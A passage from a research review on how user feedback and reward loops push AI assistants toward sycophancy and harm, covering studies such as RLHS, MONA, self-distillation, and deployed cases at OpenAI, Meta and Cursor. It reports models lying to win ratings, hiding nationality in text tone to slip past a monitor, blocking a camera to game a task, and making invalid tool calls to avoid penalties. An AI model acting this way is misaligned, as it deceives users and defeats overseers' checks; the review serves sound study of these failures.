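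| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harm in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

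Nine of the ten rates rose, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Some changes are too small to mean much on their own. Qwen's increase in misrepresentation, for example, is about four extra pitches among 1,024 test products. El and Zou's headline figure of 189% more disinformation reflects the rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts. The overall pattern is consistent with Williams and colleagues' results, but the harm was much milder after one round of training on less extreme feedback.

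A model can also become less safe even when training doesn't reward harm. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a training loop in which a model learns from itself. The teacher, a copy of the model, receives a prompt plus an extra remark, and the model learns to make the same predictions without the remark. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round.

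They used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The remark was a fixed phrase, such as "Excellent", or feedback from a simulated user who accepted refusals and often praised them. The table shows how often the models complied with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a separate safety test:

| Training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
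| Harmful requests, with "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| Harmful requests, with a simulated user's feedback | Up to 64% | Not tested |
| Selected harmless requests, with "Excellent" | 83% | 70% |

These results come from the version in which the learner trained on text written by the teacher. Training on the learner's own text usually had a smaller effect. In tests on Qwen3 models, the problem was worse in larger models.

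Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected the harmless requests in the last row by calculating which ones would push the model towards unsafe answers. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not make the models less safe, but they also gave no protection when mixed with the harmful ones, which fits the coverage condition. This experiment is only a partial test of reference data, because the model itself wrote the answers to the added requests.

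The figures also come from the stage of training at which the two safety tests together showed the most harm. On StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the answers are, the models trained on selected harmless requests reached only 24% and 21%. Still, the experiment shows that developers can't assume a loop is safe just because each request and piece of feedback looks harmless.

### Ratings given after the outcome

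Users often rate an assistant before they can know whether its advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing evaluators a simulated outcome first. Their method rests on a distinction between two estimates of the user's eventual utility, U:

- **Foresight value** is the average of U according to what the person believes after the conversation.
- **Hindsight value** is the average of U according to a model of the world that has not seen the conversation.

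In both cases, the person acts on the assistant's advice. The difference is that the assistant can raise the foresight value simply by making the person too optimistic.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. Buying a suitable television is worth up to 1, an unsuitable one −1, and nothing 0. The assistant falsely claims that one of the three has 8K, and the shopper is 95% sure it is true. The foresight value of buying that television is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so the lie earns a good rating. An accurate simulation would show that the purchase is worth −1, which is less than the 0 from buying nothing, so honesty is the better policy.

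The simulation doesn't have to be perfect to discourage lying. If it wrongly reports 8K resolution 20% of the time, the average reward for lying is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, still less than the 0 for an honest answer. Lying has the higher average reward only if the simulation is wrong more than half the time. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort a simulation that doesn't depend on what it says. But it could learn to exploit a consistent error. If the simulation always reported that one brand had 8K resolution, training would reward the assistant for recommending that brand.

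Liang and colleagues tested the method on simulated shoppers who had to ask an assistant about products' features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes. Under immediate feedback, shoppers rated the assistant as soon as the conversation ended. Under hindsight feedback, they first learned whether their purchase met their requirement. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

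| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something that failed to meet their requirement. Under hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose. Using the much smaller simulator reduced the benefit only slightly, which supports the claim that a rough simulation can be good enough. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same conflict between immediate satisfaction and utility, and hindsight feedback again improved utility.

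Liang and colleagues also tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
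| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who wanted to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two assistants about equally until they saw the outcome. A company comparing thumbs-up rates in an A/B test would therefore have had no reason to choose the better one. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, a participant's first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out.

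The training also had some effect outside shopping. On a test of how much answers shift with a user's stated preferences, where lower is better, the base model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate feedback 70.0%, and the version trained on hindsight 66.7%. These differences are small but in the expected direction.

Shopping for a product with a given feature suits this method unusually well, because a single fact settles whether the advice was good and the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. Advice about a career or a relationship has consequences that unfold over years. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers N further steps, its comparison between two assistants can be off by at most

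γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the error can be as large as 3.1 after ten steps, when the largest possible difference is 10. After 50 steps, it is at most 0.05. The proof assumes accurate outcomes, whereas a simulator's own errors are likely to grow over 50 steps.

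Like other slow measures, hindsight can't correct for a change in the user's standards, because an accurate simulator would predict high ratings from a user who had become easier to please.

### Optimising one step at a time

Shortening the horizon would not have prevented the harm in Williams and colleagues' therapy and political settings, where each conversation contained a single reply and the reward came immediately. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, though they attribute this to unstable training.

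MONA is designed to prevent harm that takes several steps. It adds an evaluator's far-sighted approval to the reward for each step. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

In a programming experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for valid and correct tests and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to make the second reward easy to earn by writing correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its programs did badly on independent tests. Under MONA, easy tests brought no benefit at the test-writing stage. The model earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs.

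**Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor rarely flagged this. Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model but had no effect on the one trained with MONA. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without knowing nationality.

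In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score by pushing in both. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

These results show that a short horizon can remove the incentive to prepare an exploit in an earlier step. MONA can work even when the evaluator's judgement is crude, as it did in the programming task, where the evaluator ignored whether the tests covered the problem. In the grid world, however, when the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera.

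Farquhar and colleagues use a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, to illustrate how MONA can reduce performance. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an evaluator would probably not have approved it. The researchers wrote in January 2025 that current systems probably didn't need MONA and that developers should first improve their monitoring. None of the experiments involved retraining the evaluator on the model's later outputs, so they don't test whether the evaluator and model would drift together over many rounds.

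### Should the evaluator see the outcome?

One version of the loan experiment seems to contradict the case for hindsight. In it, the approval for a summary depended on whether a frozen copy of the decision model made the correct decision after reading it. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, although it was optimising only one step. For future systems that people may not be able to supervise, Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend approval that ignores outcomes rather than Liang and colleagues' method.

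In the shopping task, the outcome was whether the television had the feature the shopper needed, which was what the designers cared about. But in the loan task, the outcome rewarded using nationality, which the designers wanted to prevent. Seeing the outcome helps if it is a better measure than the evaluator's first impression, and it does harm if it rewards something the evaluator would have rejected.

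For a chat assistant, the answer depends on what is measured. Measuring whether a recommended repair fixed a boiler is close to the shopping case, but measuring whether the user still subscribes six months later is closer to the loan case, since an assistant can keep subscribers by making them dependent. A developer could base the reward on outcomes where a fact can show whether the advice worked, and on an evaluator's foresight elsewhere, but neither study tested this combination.

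### Keeping old ratings across rounds

In the experiments above, old ratings either played no part in later rounds or there was only one round of feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests whether keeping them helps. In each of four rounds, a small model wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, a much larger "gold-standard" model chose the better ones, and the researchers trained a new reward model on those choices. The new reward model's training data was one of the following:

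- only the latest choices
- all the choices so far
- a sample from every round, with the total size kept constant.

All three methods did much better than a single round, in which strong optimisation drove the gold-standard score below zero. Keeping all the data worked best. Sampling from every round was only slightly better than using the latest choices alone, so the advantage of keeping everything seems to come mostly from having more data, not from any special value in the old data. By the fourth round, the full set was four times as large.

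That may be because the gold-standard model's standards never changed. A choice from the first round was just as reliable as one from the fourth, though less relevant to the trained model's latest replies. If real users gradually came to prefer flattery, ratings from the first round would preserve their earlier standards, and keeping them might help more, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

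The starting point had a clearer effect. Continuing from the previous round's model gave much worse results than restarting from the original one. After the continued model learned to exploit the reward model's errors in the second round, its average gold-standard score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The setup that continued from the previous model also updated the KL penalty's reference every round, which allowed the drift to accumulate.

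A compromise method started each round from a model partway between the previous starting point and the newly trained model. Its results improved steadily on average, but it could not fix the worst runs. A developer who lets a fault grow for several rounds may therefore have to return to an older model, since better ratings alone may not repair the current one.

The models in this study were small by current standards. The assistant had 410 million parameters and the reward models had at most 160 million. With the larger reward models, averaging scores across models from different rounds worked almost as well as keeping all the data, so the best way to carry information between rounds may depend on model size.

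### How far simulated users can stand in for people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same experiment with people and with simulated counterparts, the largest direct comparison of this kind among these studies. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated chat models two years earlier. Each now talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic one, one fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, one fine-tuned to individual participants, and one given a description of the participant in its prompt. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their background and their own account of their values and preferences.

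On average, the simulated participants ranked the models much as people did. The correlation with human rankings was at least 0.98, though with only four models to rank, a high correlation is fairly easy to achieve. Predictions for individuals were much less accurate:

| Method of predicting a person's favourite model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Simulated participant who held its own conversations | 32% |
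| Simulated participant who read the person's conversations | 40% |
| The same person's numerical ratings | 69% |

Simulated users reproduce differences between individuals poorly, which matters more for some experiments than for others. Liang and colleagues needed simulated shoppers whose reactions were realistic on average, but Williams and colleagues' result about the 2% depends on individual differences. It shows that a model can find a small exploitable group, but not how large that group is among real users.

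Kirk and colleagues also found that people and simulated participants favoured sycophantic conversations to a similar extent. For people, each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with 18% higher odds that a model would be their favourite. Simulated participants who held their own conversations were less attracted than people were to models that behaved like a friend. An experiment with simulated participants could therefore underestimate how strongly real ratings push an assistant towards emotional closeness.

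Simulated users also write differently from real ones. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that about 11.5% of real users' prompts were highly detailed, compared with 24.5% from a standard type of simulator. Simulators that followed explicit instructions about their role were much less varied than real users. If simulated users reveal more about themselves at the start than people do, experiments may overstate how easily a model can identify vulnerable users.

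Some effects carry over to people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama-3.1-8B before training and one after, and had them choose what they would rather buy. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the simulated audience's 55.9%. This confirms that the model had become more persuasive, but the choices don't show whether its descriptions were accurate.

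In Liang and colleagues' work, simulated ratings matched human ratings less closely. Simulated shoppers gave the misleading Llama-2-7B assistant the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5 before learning the outcome, while people gave the misleading Llama-3-8B assistant 3.74. The models and training methods differed, so the gap may not be entirely due to the simulation. Despite their lower ratings, the real shoppers still bought the wrong products.

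In all of these experiments, the simulated users' tastes stayed the same from one round to the next. In Williams and colleagues' study, every round brought new users who judged replies by the same instructions. The harm grew only because the model learned to exploit a fixed weakness, and any effect of months of flattery on what people want would add to it. Researchers could program simulated users to like flattery more as they receive more of it, but they would have to assume how fast that change happens, as in the recommender simulations.

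## What the record of deployed assistants shows

Real users' tastes may change in ways that simulated users' tastes did not, but the companies that run deployed assistants publish little of what they learn. The public record consists of a few engineering reports, studies of logged conversations, interviews with employees and one well-documented failure at OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

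GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memories about users and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

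Raising the weight on user ratings in small steps can change which reply a combined reward favors. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. Raising their share to 30% still leaves the frank reply 0.1 points ahead, so an increase of that size looks safe. A second increase of the same size brings the share to 40%, and the flattering reply then leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or said what its primary reward signal measured.

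Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on maths, coding, chat and personality, and ran safety tests that focused mainly on malicious users. The results generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the release process did not test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

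*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes that decision in more detail, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had produced many candidates, and the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went into the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language.

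OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also done better on daily return, a slower measure than a thumbs-up, so a company that treats returning as a sign of satisfaction could have made the same choice. OpenAI did not explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

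Using return visits to choose a version also extended optimization beyond single replies. According to OpenAI, training scored individual replies, so it did not reward the model for bringing people back. The company then compared finished candidates partly on whether people came back, much like the outer selection loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The test averages had looked good, but the most vocal users had disliked the model from the start. An average can rise while a minority strongly objects, and public complaints reached the company independently of its own metrics.

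A rollback removes only the drift that came after the restored version. The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding.

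OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try models early and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. These changes mostly affect which models OpenAI releases. They can interrupt the loop, because a withheld model can't shape the next round of ratings, but they don't make users' ratings any less favourable to flattery.

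Weak forms of two damping techniques were in place in April. The A/B test exposed a random group of users to the new model, and the primary reward signal acted as an anchor until the other changes diluted it. OpenAI does not mention a long-term holdout population, reweighted logs or a guaranteed share of independent ratings in either account. Guaranteeing a share of independent ratings would have addressed the dilution most directly.

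### Head-to-head comparisons in ChatGPT

User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before the April update. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that a shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. They wrote that ChatGPT asked people to choose between two replies millions of times a day. OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One person involved said that training used these choices much as Meta used hearts.

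Early versions of GPT-4o with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Engineers kept using the signal in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. LM Arena was a poor check on that risk because its visitors, like ChatGPT's users, choose between two replies on first reading. A bias shared by both groups would raise both scores.

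Showing users two replies side by side is a form of random exposure, and it provides more information than waiting for someone to leave a heart. In the earlier example, where an assistant disagrees in one reply out of a thousand, a million messages produced about one heart on a disagreement. A million comparisons would include about 2,000 that pair a disagreeing reply with an agreeing one. Both replies also go to the same person for the same prompt, so differences between users can't distort the result, but the comparison still measures only what people prefer at first sight.

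OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and safety systems, but it gave no figures. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Commercial pressure then worked against the damping. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", believing that the company had dealt with the worst effects. Giving user ratings less weight reduces the gain within training, but a growth target can still lead a company to choose whichever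 version keeps people coming back.

People may have complained that GPT-5 was cold because months with GPT-4o had changed what they expected from an assistant. Or they may always have liked a warm tone, and GPT-4o may have attracted more people like them. Keeping a random group on the original 2024 version of GPT-4o could have helped to separate these explanations. If that group had found GPT-5 just as cold, the later updates to GPT-4o would be an unlikely cause.

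### The cost of more hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues chose hearts as Meta's training signal partly because they predicted retention. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The analysis adjusted for first-day chatbot use, but people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

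The A/B test compared three models that differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means only about 280 more hearts per million messages. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements and is based on all the replies in its test. The heart results are also less certain than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the middle version runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and it treats every message as independent, although one person may send many.

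Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The heart model also scored some justified refusals too low and was poor at telling factual from false answers. Filtering its training data barely helped with refusals, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

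The anchors from annotators limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, so that a farewell would earn credit only at the real end of a conversation. They suspect the farewells please users in the short term but reduce long-term engagement, though they don't report whether either version improved retention.

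### How users rate potentially disempowering conversations

Meta's results show what people reward with hearts, but not whether they also reward replies that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, investigated this at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. They used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025, looking for three risks:

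- The user could form false beliefs.
- The user hands moral judgements over to Claude.
- The user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

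Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where the transcript suggested that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs.

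Those low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often recognised such cases by expressions of regret. The contrast still indicates what a slow outcome measure might catch. A person who sends a message that Claude wrote and then sees it damage a relationship may well regret sending it. Someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may never discover the error, and would probably still report satisfaction in a later survey.

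The study can't show that the risky replies caused the good ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who ask Claude for personal support may rate more generously.

Moderate and severe risks also became more common in rated conversations during the year, especially from about June 2025. Either an amplifying loop or users' growing willingness to confide in Claude would produce this trend. The mix of ratings may have changed too. If better models make fewer basic errors, people leave fewer ratings about them, and personal conversations make up more of the sample.

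Sharma and colleagues also tested one possible source of damping, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose from larger and larger sets of replies. The size of the set made little difference to how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Training with this reward model would therefore do little to encourage such replies or to counteract pressure towards them from user ratings.

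### Where sycophancy enters training

A feedback loop needs an initial deviation to amplify, and researchers disagree about which stage of training produces it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the disagreement comes from counting only how often a model changes its answer. If the right answer leads by 2 units of log-odds and a user's claim reduces that lead by 1.5, the answer stays the same even though the claim had a strong effect. A model can therefore seem to resist users only because it started out more certain.

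Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure certainty and influence separately in 13 versions of open models, including base models, which have had no training as assistants. Claims such as "I think the answer is B" influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable person's. Base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected to them. Every version with assistant training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, including versions that had learned from example replies but had no preference training.

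Sycophancy can therefore arise before a model has received any ratings from live users. This limits what a KL penalty can do, because the reference model is usually the version from just before RLHF and may already have both faults. The models in the study had only about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and giving way on a multiple-choice question may have different causes from flattery in open conversation.

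Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the ratings themselves. Working at Meta, they used a language model to judge how agreeable replies were in three datasets of human preferences:

| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
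| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was reportedly weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. But repeated selection can amplify a weak preference. When two replies in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. In the earlier model of users choosing between two replies, that preference multiplies the share of a rare kind of reply by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 per round, and stopping the growth takes about 15% reference data. The growth factor for Community Alignment is only 1.05. Both factors are rough upper estimates for flattery because they also count deserved agreement.

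The choice of raters matters more when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators for Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, preferred the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. A developer who wants reference data to counteract flattery would do better with ratings like those in Community Alignment than with votes from a site like Chatbot Arena.

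Replacing people with an automated judge isn't necessarily safer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that scored replies on values such as empathy and social harmony. Instructions that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted results in both directions.

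The largest measured effect came after training. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Even a past conversation with a different person raised it, while long neutral text slightly reduced it. OpenAI likewise found that stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. Reference data without such profiles would not cover this situation.

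### How a verbal habit spread between models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a feedback loop that began with a reward the company had designed and grew over several generations of models. The company was investigating why its models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT.

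The main source of ChatGPT's goblin mentions was an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train this personality gave higher scores to replies with creature words. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 67% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest.

The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions as in replies with them. OpenAI reuses replies written by its models as examples in later training, and it found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. In March 2026 it retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Mentions rose again in that model, although it never launched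 with the Nerdy personality.

Mentions of goblins rose after OpenAI retired the personality, which suggests that the loop could sustain itself. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had already trained on the faulty reward, which could also explain the increase. The case shows why example replies from earlier models can't serve as reference data. Goblins were unusually easy to trace because engineers could search for the word. Flattery would be much harder to filter out because it takes many forms.

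### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a far faster loop at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The company releases a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a fixed set of tests for serious faults before release.

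Even a loop gain of 1.02 doubles a deviation in 35 rounds, which takes about a week at this speed.

In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error. Edit survival takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up and is a stricter test, but code can also survive because nobody has checked it.

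Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It has to make tool calls in a set format to read files or run commands, and the team originally discarded examples in which a call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded example scores 0. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

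Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid the risk of a bad edit, because part of its reward depended on the code it wrote. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more of them. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the team noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each trick becomes a bug report. This is plausible when a trick stops people from getting their work done. The argument is less reassuring for chat, where users may like the faulty behavior. Cursor found both problems because they left visible traces, invalid calls in one case and a falling number of edits in the other.

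Training on such fresh data also avoids the extreme importance weights that make old text logs hard to use, because the model that produced the data is the same, or nearly the same, as the one in training. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

That advantage may conflict with Cursor's plans for slower feedback. Composer now usually gets a reaction within an hour, but the company expects agents to work for several hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user can judge finished work. But if the user responds after eight hours, a five-hour cycle will already have replaced the version that did the work. Cursor would have to slow the cycle down or learn from an older version's data.

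### Damping techniques in published accounts

Companies have published very little about holdout populations, deliberate random exposure or off-policy evaluation in chat products. The table shows what OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have described:

| Technique | ChatGPT | Meta's chatbot | Cursor's Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exposure | Side-by-side replies, A/B tests | A/B tests | A/B tests |
| Long-term holdout population | None described | None described | None described |
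| Reweighted logs | None described | None described | Mostly avoided by using fresh data |
| Slow outcome measure | Daily return, when choosing a version | Retention, when choosing the signal | Survival of edits |
| Short-sighted objective | Scores for single replies | Scores for single replies | Feedback usually within an hour |
| Fixed reference data | Primary reward signal, contents undisclosed | Annotators' ratings and a KL penalty | Fixed tests before release, none described in training |

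Meta's heart model, a direct method, comes closest to off-policy evaluation, but its accuracy on past versions doesn't guarantee accuracy on a model trained to exploit it. The clearest use of importance weights with real users is still the health-coaching study, which had only seven participants.

Only Meta has published a live comparison of otherwise identical assistants with and without training on user reactions, and that test covered a single round. Companies may run long-term holdouts without saying so. They decide what to publish, often after a success or a public failure, so we can't tell from the record how often an assistant drifts unnoticed. None of these accounts covers people who stopped using the product. As on recommender platforms, a control group would also need a model that had not trained on everyone else's ratings.

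## What trials with people show about ratings and later outcomes

A later outcome measure improves on an immediate rating only if the two disagree when the rating is misleading. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different chat assistants and questioning them immediately afterward and again weeks later. They don't retrain the assistants during a trial, so a trend over those weeks mostly reflects changes in the people. Company records rarely support this inference because the model changes while people are using it.

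### Flattery and the wish to return

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales:

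| Question | Flattering version compared with critical version |
|---|---|
| Were you in the right? | +1.03 |
| Should you apologise, make amends or change? | −0.49 |
| How good were the replies? | +0.46 |
| Would you use this model again for similar questions? | +0.61 |

Training on either of the last two answers would favour flattery. Only the answers about willingness to repair the conflict counted against it, and participants gave those in the same sitting as the others. A measure of something other than the assistant can therefore disagree with ratings without being slow to collect.

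In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people imagined themselves in disputes where online voters had judged them to be in the wrong. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. A third experiment had no neutral version, so part of the gap it found may come from people's reactions to criticism. Some of its participants may also have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues measured only intentions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, the flattering assistant had not made people blame the other person more.

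### Wanting more and liking less

A month of use can change what people want from an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

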